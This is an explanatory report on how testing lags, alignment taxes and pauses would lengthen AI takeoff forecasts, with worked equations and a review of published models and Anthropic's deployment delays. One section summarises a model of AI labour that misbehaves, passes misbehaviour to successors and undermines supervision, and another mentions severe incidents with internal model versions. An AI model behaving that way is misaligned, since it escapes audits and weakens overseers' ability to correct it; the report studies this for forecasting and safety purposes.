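# Safety delays, alignment taxes and triggered pauses in AI takeoff forecasts

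## Takeoff forecasts and the three ways safety can slow them

A takeoff forecast estimates how long AI will take to get from one level of ability to a much higher one, once AI systems do a large part of AI research themselves. The length of this period of fast progress, called takeoff, determines how much time people have to study and react to each new system before a stronger one arrives. Most forecasters estimate how fast developers could technically go. But developers may hold a model back for testing, accept slower research in exchange for safer systems, or pause after a worrying result, and any of these could make takeoff longer.

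### Milestones and research feedback

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular AI forecasts, defines takeoff duration as the time from Automated Coder (AC) to Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). An AI counts as an AC if the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. A TED-AI matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of cognitive work. Some forecasters measure to superintelligence instead, which makes their durations longer even if they expect the same pace of progress.

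A TED-AI is much more capable than an AC. An AC can write all of a company's code, but it may be worse than a good human researcher at choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. Forecasters therefore often track a milestone between the two, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human research team in the world working without AI.

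Progress along this stretch depends heavily on compute, the specialised chips and the data centres and electricity needed to run them. A developer divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. The research share is the fraction that goes to capability research.

Progress also depends on research feedback, the loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. This loop seems to be running already, before AC. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. That figure is uncertain, since METR would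 not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

### The reference equation

The large forecasting models have many parts, which makes it hard to see what a single safety measure does to the result. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts the whole takeoff into one equation that can be solved by hand:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^e

F is capability, on an index that runs from 0 at AC to 1 at TED-AI, and dF/dt is the gain per month. K is the developer's total compute and x is the research share, so xK is the compute used for capability research. The returns exponent e sets how strongly research speed responds to that compute. φ(F) is research productivity, meaning how fast research goes with a given amount of compute when the developer's best model has capability F. The equation captures research feedback through φ, which rises as F rises.

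In Gan's example, compute doubles every 6 months and the exponent e is 0.5, so a developer must quadruple its research compute to double its research speed. The research share is 50 percent of compute, safety research gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. With the same compute, research is ten times as productive at TED-AI as at AC. At full speed, the takeoff takes 18 months.

These numbers are illustrative judgments, not estimates. The 18 months come from *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for regulating AI development, which offers the figure "for the sake of example". A companion paper, Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), labels compute growth, the exponent and the tenfold rise in productivity as assumptions, and fits the overall speed so that the answer comes out at 18 months. The equation therefore gives no independent support for an 18-month takeoff,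 but it can be used to calculate how a change would affect an assumed full-speed duration. For comparison, the medians in the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for the same stretch run from 9 to 18 months, with 90th percentiles between 3.6 and 15.5 years.

The solution takes a few lines. Compute doubles every 6 months and e is 0.5, so research capacity, the term (xK)^e, doubles every 12 months at a fixed research share. Productivity grows as 10^F. Moving everything that depends on F to one side and everything that depends on time to the other, then integrating, gives the month t at which the developer reaches capability F:

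t = 12 × log₂[1 + 2.03 × (1 − 10^−F)]

| Capability F | Research productivity (AC = 1) | Month reached | Months since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.50 | 3.2 | 15.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 1.9 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 1.0 |

The developer spends the first 11 months on the first quarter of the capability scale and the last month on the final quarter, reaching halfway at about month 15. Progress is similarly lopsided if a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 and the other values are unchanged, with halfway coming at about month 32. Capability has no natural unit, and a value of 0.5 means only that research has become about 3.2 times as productive as it was at AC, not that the AI can do half of what top experts do.

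Compute growth and research feedback contribute about equally to the speed of the takeoff. If research productivity stayed at its AC level while compute kept growing, the takeoff would last about 30 months. With feedback but no growth in compute it would last about 32 months, and with neither, 81. Over the 18 months that the takeoff lasts with both, compute grows eightfold, which with an exponent of 0.5 makes research about 2.8 times as fast. Feedback multiplies that by ten, for a 28-fold rise, but most of the speedup from feedback comes at the very end, when little of the scale is left to cover.

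### Where safety enters the equation

Delaying the use of new models for research changes φ. In the basic equation, researchers start using each new model the moment it exists. If the company instead tests every model for some months before letting it do AI research, research productivity depends on the capability the frontier had that many months ago, so φ(F(t)) becomes φ(F(t − ℓ)), where ℓ is the internal-use lag. The size of the slowdown depends on how far the frontier has moved during the lag. A three-month lag that begins at month 12 of the full-speed path cuts research speed by about 24 percent at first, because the older model is only slightly worse. The same lag beginning at month 17 cuts it by about 54 percent. Without research feedback, φ would be flat and the lag would not slow research at all. The AI Futures Project, which has suggested a mandatory lag of about nine months, sees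 this as a point in the rule's favour, because people who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research should expect the rule to hardly slow anyone down and so have little reason to object to it.

An alignment tax is the extra cost, lost performance or lost time that a developer accepts to make a system safer. It enters the equation as a factor on research speed. If monitoring the AI researchers slows all work by 10 percent, the right-hand side is multiplied by 0.9. A safety measure that takes compute away from capability research lowers x instead, and the exponent reduces the effect. Cutting the research share from 50 to 40 percent removes a fifth of the research compute but lowers speed by only about 11 percent. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of a much larger shift, in which capability research takes 66 percent of a company's compute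 without pacing and 20 percent with it. Under the reference equation, that change would cut research to about 55 percent of its earlier speed. The 66 percent figure also suggests that a research share of 50 percent is not an extreme assumption.

A pause sets x to zero for a time. Capability then stays constant, while compute keeps growing unless the pause also stops the building and installation of chips. Work on algorithms stops too, which makes this pause stricter than what many people mean by the term. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if a rule only delays training runs, researchers can keep improving their algorithms, and the unused improvements could produce a sudden jump in capability once training resumes.

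All three are means of pacing, which is deliberately moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed. Lifland distinguishes unconditional pacing, such as a fixed cap on research compute throughout the takeoff, from conditional pacing, which applies only when some condition holds. A triggered pause is conditional because it starts when a measured capability or risk crosses a threshold and ends when a stated condition is met. The equation needs an extra rule that determines at each moment whether x is zero. The same goes for a requirement to have certain safeguards in place. The safeguard may act as a tax on speed, but the requirement only has force if a developer who fails to meet it faces a consequence. In the proposals Lifland considers, that consequence is a restriction on research inputs.

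The equation has no term for how safe the AI is, so Gan needs separate equations for safety knowledge and for risk. A one-year pause with fixed dates delays TED-AI by the same amount whether that year's safety research succeeds or achieves nothing. If the pause instead ends only when some safety problem has been solved, the length of the takeoff depends on how hard the problem turns out to be, which nobody knows beforehand.

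### Arrival date, duration and release date

An arrival date is the date a milestone is reached. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his AC forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. Readers can't infer the takeoff duration, the time from AC to TED-AI, from that change alone. Arrival dates and takeoff duration are easy to confuse because the date of TED-AI is the date of AC plus the takeoff duration. Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028 therefore depends on both when AC arrives and how long takeoff lasts, and readers can't work out either from that estimate alone.

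The same delay can appear to lengthen or shorten the takeoff, depending on when it happens. Suppose capability research stops for 12 months while compute keeps growing. If it stops just after AC, AC arrives on time. Research then resumes with four times the compute, so it runs twice as fast and reaches TED-AI 11.2 months later. The takeoff lasts 23.2 months instead of 18. If research stops just before AC, AC arrives a year late and the takeoff lasts only 11.2 months. TED-AI arrives on the same day in both cases, 5.2 months later than at full speed, but a forecaster who looked only at the length of the takeoff would think the first stop added about five months and the second removed nearly seven.

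The delay is longer than 5.2 months at earlier capability levels. In both cases, the developer reaches the levels just above AC a full year late and makes up the time only gradually. Gan reasons that a rival could overtake the developer at any point, not only at the end, and therefore measures delay at every capability level and takes the largest, which is 12 months here. How much time the developer makes up depends on the growth in compute. If compute did not grow during the stop either, TED-AI would be the full 12 months late.

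The equation does not include the release date, when the public gets access to a model, because F is the capability of the best model the developer has, released or not. The AI Futures Project gives 7 April 2026 as the date of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 24 February as the date of its internal deployment, so the company's staff had already been using the model for six weeks. If a developer lengthens this lag between internal deployment and release for safety testing but keeps using the model for research, the takeoff still lasts 18 months by the reference equation. The public sees the progress later, however, and late in the takeoff this leaves a large gap between public and internal models. With a release lag of three months, the newest public model on the day the company reaches TED-AI would be the one from month 15, not quite halfway up the scale.

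An internal-use lag, by contrast, slows research whether or not customers already have the model. A company could release a model once it had passed the tests for public use and still keep it out of AI research for several more months. The AI Futures Project expects its proposed nine-month rule to have this effect, and calls the result a "negative internal-public gap", in which the public uses stronger models than those used for AI research.

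## What existing takeoff models assume about safety

Most published takeoff models leave out safety delays, alignment taxes and pauses. Some let a user imitate a safety rule, for example by limiting compute, but the user has to choose the rule and when it applies. Forecasters also differ in how clearly they say that their dates leave out deliberate slowdowns.

### Models of compute and the economy

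Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published the Full Takeoff Model in the 2023 report *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Davidson measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could automate all of them. The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software quality. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do all these tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20 percent of them. The model simulates how quickly spending, better chips and better algorithms close that gap as AI speeds up the work. Across 10,000 simulations, the median takeoff is 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th of 12.5.

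In these simulations, AI systems start work as soon as they are good enough. Davidson lists this as a limitation, though he expects short lags in AI research and chip production, where there are no customers to win over and fewer regulations. In his own forecast, he makes takeoff about 30 percent longer to account for deployment delays and other practical frictions, such as gathering data. That allows for ordinary testing and gradual release, but he says explicitly that he does not adjust for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as holding back deployment for more than six months for fear of a catastrophe. He also adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, because progress might come suddenly. The two corrections nearly cancel, moving the median from 2.9 years to 3.

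One of Davidson's intermediate results gives a rough upper limit on how much an internal-use lag could lengthen takeoff. Takeoff lasts about 5 years with his best-guess inputs and about 12 years without any automation by AI. In this model, then, a permanent ban on using AI in AI research could make takeoff at most about two and a half times as long. The effect would be smaller than that, because the 12-year case also removes AI from chip design and the rest of the economy.

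The research group Epoch AI later built a more detailed economic model, *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025). In it, investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximize the present value of people's consumption. The planner never has a reason to wait for safety, because dangerous AI systems cause no losses in the model. GATE also has no competing companies, so it can't show a developer holding a system back or rushing it out to beat a rival.

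A GATE user can cap the size of training runs to simulate regulation, or tax hardware to slow the growth of compute. The user can then compare outcomes with and without such a rule, but the model doesn't predict whether anyone will adopt it. Epoch AI calls the outputs "conditional forecasts" rather than its own forecasts of the future, and considers the model's qualitative patterns more reliable than its numbers.

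### Models of automated AI research

Davidson and Houlden study a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate without more chips. Their main evidence is the downward trend in the compute AI needs to reach a given level of performance. They ask what software feedback could do and leave aside whether developers would choose to hold back. If someone added a pause to their analysis, a developer couldn't make up any of the lost time afterwards, because its stock of chips is fixed.

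*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, but does not combine them into a single estimate of takeoff length. In the scenario, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence takes place over the course of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. The 65 percent figure works mathematically like an alignment tax because it multiplies the speed of everything. But it reflects every reason events were slower than the scenario, so it does not separate any time companies spent on safety from forecasting errors.

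The AI Futures Project replaced the forecasting models behind the scenario with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. In it, the speed of research depends on coding work, compute for experiments, and research taste (skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments). AI takes over the coding first, which brings the developer to AC. Better coding then helps less and less, because experiments still need scarce compute. Progress from there to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone comes mainly from research taste. After SAR, AI does all the research. Takeoff accelerates if research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Otherwise, it can stall until more compute arrives. None of these parts represents safety testing, safety research or a decision to wait.

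The model's milestone dates come from extrapolating trends. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and guessed that AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. He expected the part of the uplift above 1 to double every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028. His full forecast, which also draws on other evidence, is six months earlier.

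These trends come from companies that already test their models and do some safety research. An extrapolation therefore implicitly includes the effects of today's safety work, even when it is supposed to show progress at full speed. Someone who adds an alignment tax to such a forecast should add only the increase over current practice, to avoid counting today's safety work twice.

### The "technically feasible" condition

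In the same August update, Lifland and colleagues announced that their forecasts are conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that they had been unclear before. Their supplementary materials had implied that they were adjusting for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. In practice they had not thought much about it, and some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. They chose the condition because they considered a full-speed forecast more informative than an attempt to weigh the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. Under this condition, their dates for AC were:

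| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The admission makes the group's older forecasts harder to compare with its August ones. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave unconditional medians of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, both about half a year later than the August medians. If either man was allowing for slowdowns in April, part of his change comes from answering a different question rather than from new evidence about AI.

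In their update of 10 November 2026, published after METR estimated faster progress at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that SAR will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They give a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028, presumably under the same condition. Extrapolating staff reports of AI's effect on their own productivity gives a date of mid-2028 for SAR, while a straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027. The AI Futures Model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only simulations in which AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast, and a later date when the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. In August, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

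The November wording is looser than the August wording. If a developer moves a fifth of its capability-research compute to safety, an 18-month takeoff lengthens to a little over 19 months under the reference equation. The developer is no longer going as fast as it technically can, but few people would call this a substantial slowdown. The difference in wording hardly matters for a change of that size, but a six-month testing rule might or might not count as a substantial slowdown.

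The economist Karthik Tadepalli disputes the technical part of the forecast. His *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) argues that METR's findings cover the automation of AI research but not the step from SAR to TED-AI, which may depend on data from fields outside AI. He also thinks growth in compute for experiments explains more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR allows, and he doubts the large productivity gains that staff report. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its frontier models. OpenAI researchers' answers to a similar question imply a factor of about 1.3. If Tadepalli is right, research feedback is weaker than in the November forecasts, and a lag before internal use would slow research less.

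### Adjustments outside the model

Each forecaster in the group uses judgment to adjust the model's output. In December 2025 Lifland moved his AC median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. But he made his takeoff forecast faster, raising the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of AC from 43 to 60 percent, mostly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He still made the same kinds of adjustment in August. None of them represents a safety delay, though a reader who saw only the later AC date might mistake it for one.

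Halstead's adjustment looks more like a delay. Real AI research has more steps that must happen one after another than an idealised model does, and some of them may be unknown. In each simulation, Halstead therefore sets a minimum takeoff length of six months with 25 percent probability. This cuts the model's probability of a takeoff shorter than six months by a quarter and leaves longer takeoffs unchanged. A compulsory three-month test, by contrast, could lengthen an 18-month takeoff as well as a four-month one. To allow for faster chip production, Halstead also sets a maximum takeoff length, which shortens some takeoffs. The maximum is two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability.

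Halstead mentions one way safety problems could slow progress without anyone deciding to slow down. AI systems that are technically skilled but poorly aligned, or that reason badly about what is true, may be of limited use to researchers. If alignment and reasoning about what is true improve more slowly than technical skill, coding uplift could level off before AC. He notes that today's uplift figures already include the current effect of this problem, so his concern is that it could get worse.

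### Correction of misbehaviour as a rate

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has built a model of AI governability in which safety changes over time. The model divides the AI labour that builds new AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. Labour is uncooperative if a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to pass the same behaviour on to later systems. Cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative systems by accident, which the group calls leakage. Monitoring and repair move labour back towards the cooperative pool by covering some fraction of the misbehaviour and correcting what they cover at a certain speed.

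With EleutherAI's central values, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 percent, above the 10 percent that the group treats as high risk. Halving leakage would bring it to just under 10 percent, as would making detection and repair three to six times as effective.

A simpler calculation helps show why leakage matters so much. Suppose a fixed fraction of cooperative work turns uncooperative in each period, and repair turns a fixed fraction of uncooperative work back. For the uncooperative share to settle at 25 percent, the repair fraction must be three times the leakage fraction. Halving the leakage would bring the share down only to about 14 percent. EleutherAI's model gives a larger improvement because uncooperative systems also undermine supervision, so having fewer of them makes repair more effective.

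The model takes the growth of AI labour as given, so it can't forecast takeoff. Its results depend on the amount of AI labour, and the group converts them into months by assuming steady exponential growth. The starting point is when AI does as much of the development work as people do. In the typical failing case, a fifth of AI behaviour is uncooperative by the time AI labour has grown tenfold, about 1.4 years later. In the fastest failures, this happens after a single doubling, or 5 months. Slower growth would give people more time to notice the uncooperative behaviour.

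But a high uncooperative share does not slow the growth of AI labour in the model. A takeoff forecast based on these results would need an added rule for how developers respond to what they observe. A rule based on observed misbehaviour would sometimes fail, since EleutherAI finds that every safe path closely resembles some unsafe one. The model is also crude, as the group acknowledges. It treats all misbehaviour as spreading to later systems, which is not true today. If most misbehaviour never spreads, the uncooperative share stays small.

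### Conditional forecasts and expected dates

A full-speed forecast is useful for policy because it describes what happens if nobody intervenes. A regulator can compare it with a second run that includes a rule, and the difference is the rule's effect. If the first run already included a guess about regulation, the regulator would count part of the rule's effect twice. Full-speed forecasts also avoid circularity. The AI Futures Project hopes its forecasts will persuade companies and governments to pause or pace development, so a forecast of what will really happen would have to include its own influence on them.

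Conditional forecasts are less useful to people who need to plan around real dates. A school system or a pension fund needs to know when AI will match top experts, including any slowdowns. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If developers slow down substantially in 2027 and no SAR appears, the November forecast will be neither right nor wrong, and people may disagree about whether the slowdown was substantial enough to void it. A conditional forecast is still the better starting point for estimating the effect of safety measures, but it would help if the forecasters also gave their probability of a slowdown.

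Davidson and the AI Futures Project both use the phrase "all things considered" for forecasts that they have corrected for the technical gaps in their models. Davidson's forecast still leaves out an unusually large effort to slow down, and the AI Futures Project's August version leaves out deliberate slowdowns altogether. The phrase could easily mislead a reader into thinking that these forecasts cover everything that might happen.

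Press reports and commentary often omit the condition. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the group's new date for superintelligence, without a condition. This was hardly the newspaper's fault, since the group had not yet settled what it was forecasting. By November the condition was explicit, but the update's title omits it: the intelligence explosion looks like it "Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the main text of his reply, Tadepalli summarizes the forecast as superintelligence in 2027. This matters little to his argument, which is about technical speed, but someone who read only his summary would not learn that the forecast does not cover a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, includes the condition, noting that the timelines lengthen if companies or governments pace or pause development.

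Readers have also misread these dates in other ways. Seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

People are more likely to slow down when progress is alarmingly fast, so a full-speed forecast can't be turned into an expected date just by multiplying by the overall chance of no slowdown. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance, the middle of the November range, that TED-AI is technically reachable before 2028, and a 30 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. If the two were independent, the chance of TED-AI before 2028 would be 50 percent times 0.7, or 35 percent. If instead the chance of a slowdown is 50 percent when TED-AI is reachable by then and 10 percent when it is not, the overall chance of a slowdown is still 30 percent, but the chance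 of TED-AI before 2028 is only 25 percent.

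## Delays for testing and release

After training a model, a developer decides separately when its own researchers may use it and when customers may. A full-speed forecast assumes that researchers get it immediately. Testing can delay either date, but only a delay to researchers' use slows takeoff much.

A long release lag can still slow research a little, because the company earns less revenue to spend on compute and collects less data from users.

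The release lag mainly affects how far public models trail internal ones. With a lag of six weeks, the best public model is about 0.03 behind the best internal one on the capability scale at month 6 of the reference takeoff, and about 0.3 behind on the day the company reaches TED-AI.

The effects of an internal-use lag build up from one model to the next. Researchers who have to wait to use a better model take longer to build its successor, and then have to wait again to use that one.

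### The delay equation

Written out in full, the reference equation with an internal-use lag of ℓ months is:

dF/dt = φ(F(t − ℓ)) × (xK)^e

Only the AI doing the research is old. The compute is current, and people can still learn from studying the newest model.

The equation also needs capability values from before AC, because for the first ℓ months after AC the researchers use models from before it. Gan extends the full-speed curve backwards to supply these values. With a nine-month lag, the model researchers use on the day of AC has a capability of −0.08, slightly weaker than an AC, and research runs at 83 percent of the speed the AC would allow.

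Without a lag, research feedback is immediate, and capability would become infinite at month 19.2 if the reference equation still held beyond TED-AI. Real progress would reach some limit first.

A nine-month lag prevents capability from becoming infinite at a finite date. During the first nine months, researchers use only models that existed before AC, so their discoveries can't yet speed up their work. Capability reaches 0.13 by month 9. From month 9 to month 18, they use the models from the first nine months, and capability reaches 0.42. In each nine-month block, the developer uses only models of finite ability that existed before the block began, so it can make only finite progress. Research still accelerates because each block's models are better than the last. At month 19.2, when the equation without a lag breaks down, the lagged developer is not quite halfway to TED-AI.

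The lag has its largest effect when progress is fast. Because research productivity grows as 10^F, using an older model multiplies research speed by:

10^−[F(t) − F(t − ℓ)]

The expression in square brackets is the distance the frontier has moved during the lag. If capability has risen by 0.1 since the research model was new, research runs at 79 percent of the speed the newest model would allow. If it has risen by 0.6, research runs at 25 percent. Solving the delay equation numerically for a nine-month lag gives this path:

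| Month | Best model (F) | Model used for research (F) | Research speed, as a share of speed with the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 83% |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 74% |
| 18 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 52% |
| 24 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 29% |
| 25.6 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 23% |

The takeoff lasts 25.6 months instead of 18. The developer is 2.6 months late reaching a capability of 0.25, 4.5 months late reaching 0.5 and 7.6 months late reaching TED-AI. The final quarter of the capability scale takes 2.4 months instead of one. Research at the end is about 12 times as fast as at the start, compared with 28 times in a full-speed takeoff.

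The assumed history makes little difference. If the developer could use an AC-level model throughout the first nine months, TED-AI would arrive at about month 25.3. The strength of research feedback matters much more. At month 18 the lag cuts research speed by 48 percent. If research were only three times as productive at TED-AI as at AC, the same gap between the two models would cut research speed by 27 percent.

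Real models also arrive in steps, while the equation treats them as a continuous stream. A company that finishes a new model every two months is using one that is a month old on average, even with no delay for testing. The reference takeoff omits this lag, so it slightly overstates how quickly research can benefit from new capability.

### Short and long lags

The same calculation for other lags shows that the added time does not grow in proportion:

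| Internal-use lag | Takeoff duration | Added to 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | about 20 months | about 2 months |
| 3 months | about 21.5 months | about 3.5 months |
| 9 months | 25.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 21 months (Gan) | 30 months | 12 months |

A six-week lag adds more than six weeks because it applies to every model in the takeoff. Stopping all research once for six weeks would delay TED-AI by six weeks at most. A lag slows research throughout the takeoff, and the lost progress makes later research models weaker too.

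Long lags extend takeoff by less than their own length, most obviously because compute keeps growing whichever model the researchers use. With Gan's 21-month lag, takeoff lasts about 30 months, roughly as long as it would if research productivity stayed at its AC level. The researchers have only pre-AC models for most of that time, and models slightly better than an AC for the last nine months. A lag that long removes nearly all the benefit of research feedback, so a longer one can remove little more.

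Gan repeats the exercise for a full-speed takeoff of 36 months. In that case, adding 12 months requires a 22-month lag and makes the takeoff a third longer, compared with two thirds longer in the 18-month case. When progress is slower, the frontier moves less far ahead of the model that researchers are using.

### Retraining as a built-in delay

The need to retrain models already delays AI research, for reasons unrelated to safety. A better training method does not improve the AI systems doing research until someone trains a model with it, and a frontier training run takes about three months. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) examines whether this delay would prevent such an explosion. The note, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is the closest published analogue to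 an internal-use lag, although Davidson calls it rough and asks for feedback on its methods.

Davidson's first method counts software doublings. One doubling means that developers can train an equally capable model with half the compute. His best guess is that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the length of a training run, which they can do by using one more doubling to train an equally capable model in half the time rather than a more capable one in the same time. The cycle then needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. If one doubling had been enough without retraining, two would now be needed. Retraining therefore slows the most extreme takeoffs most, as an internal-use lag does.

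This argument assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter. If some steps in training have to happen one after another and can't be compressed, the delay could be much larger. Davidson treats software research and training as separate stages. This exaggerates the delay, because researchers can keep working while a model trains.

His second method is a simple simulation that starts when AI has just automated AI research. It measures the months until software capability goes to infinity in the model:

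| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 100 days | First training run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining about triples the length of the explosion if a training run takes 100 days, and about doubles it if a run takes 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion shorter than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already become shorter or developers find large gains that do not require retraining. Such gains could come from running existing models more efficiently or improving them after their main training.

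The 20 percent and threefold figures come from different assumptions about how suddenly automation arrives. In the doubling argument, developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short when the explosion begins. The simulation starts with software progress ten times as fast as in 2025 but training runs still as long as they were that year. The smaller figure is therefore more plausible if automation is gradual, and the larger if it comes as a sudden jump.

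The threefold figure also combines delay with the effect of having less compute for research. The version with retraining uses half its compute for training, which leaves only half for software research, while the version without retraining uses all its compute for software research. The slowdown from reduced research compute is closer to an alignment tax than to a lag.

Retraining does not rule out a runaway in Davidson's model, because better software keeps shortening the time retraining takes. Safety tests get shorter only if the testers also get faster. Tests run by AI systems may well speed up, but a test that requires people to observe a model in use for a month will not, nor will a waiting period set by law. If testing takes 30 days, its share of the total wait rises from less than a quarter to three quarters as training time falls from 100 days to ten.

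In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added training time to its model by explicitly simulating the leading developer's training run. The group describes the result as "a somewhat slower takeoff", with a lower chance of very fast ones. Halstead sets a minimum takeoff length to allow for unknown sequential steps, and gives retraining as an example of a step that the model had previously missed.

A safety lag added to these newer forecasts should therefore cover only the time after training ends, because counting from the discovery of a new method would include the training run twice. The AI Futures Project also counts from the end of training in its proposal to allow only older models in AI research.

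### How long developers wait now

Developers publish some evidence about their delays in system cards, which report a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives an unusually clear example of a delay before internal use. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's internal systems. For the first time, the company held a model back from widespread internal use for a 24-hour alignment review.

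Applying a one-day lag to every model in the reference takeoff would add less than two days to the 18 months. A full-speed forecast that assumes immediate internal use therefore closely matches what Anthropic did in this case. The evidence covers one company and one model, and a review that found something alarming could have lasted longer. But a lag long enough to matter for takeoff would be a large change from this practice.

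A day is also a short time to find problems. Anthropic reports that it discovered some weaknesses in its safety processes only after staff had used the model. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic attributes nearly all the severe incidents to earlier internal versions and considers the final model greatly improved. Employees therefore had access to a less reliable version than outsiders later received.

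Outsiders waited the full six weeks between the model's internal deployment and the publication of its system card. Before publishing the card, Anthropic collected results from external testers, including government organisations, who examined risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. If none of these testers had the model before Anthropic's staff did, their tests took at most six weeks.

Even then, Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which would be useful to attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic gave access only to partner organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, and only for cybersecurity. Its safety policy did not require this restriction. The restriction left the model's public release lag with no end date, but it did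 not affect research inside Anthropic.

The public got a model of a similar class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. That was 63 days after the restricted release and 105 days after staff first had broad access to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 is a later model, so the 105 days are not a true release lag. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, it has the same underlying weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use without the extra safeguards. When Fable 5's safeguards detect cybersecurity work, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. The public therefore had most of the new model's general abilities by June, but not its strongest cyber skills.

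Fable 5 also has safeguards against helping others develop frontier language models. When a request involves work such as building systems to train a model across many chips, an Opus model handles it instead. Anthropic says it is concerned about speeding up rival developers who may not take similar precautions. Its own staff use Mythos 5 for AI research. For this kind of work, the release of Fable 5 did not close the gap between the company and the public, and a forecaster who looked only at release dates would miss that gap.

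## Alignment taxes as a factor on research speed

Safety measures can slow research even if staff use every new model on the day training ends. A developer may use compute for safety research, pay people to check AI output, or accept a safer model that does some tasks less well.

### Three kinds of tax

*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea of an alignment tax to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularizing the term. Yudkowsky framed the tax as added development time in his 2017 essay *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, used the term for everything given up by insisting on aligned AI. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* summarizes his two responses, which are to get developers to accept the tax, through persuasion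 or agreements among them, and to reduce it, for example by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easiest to align. In a takeoff forecast, accepting the tax makes takeoff longer, while reducing it lets a developer get the same safety with less delay.

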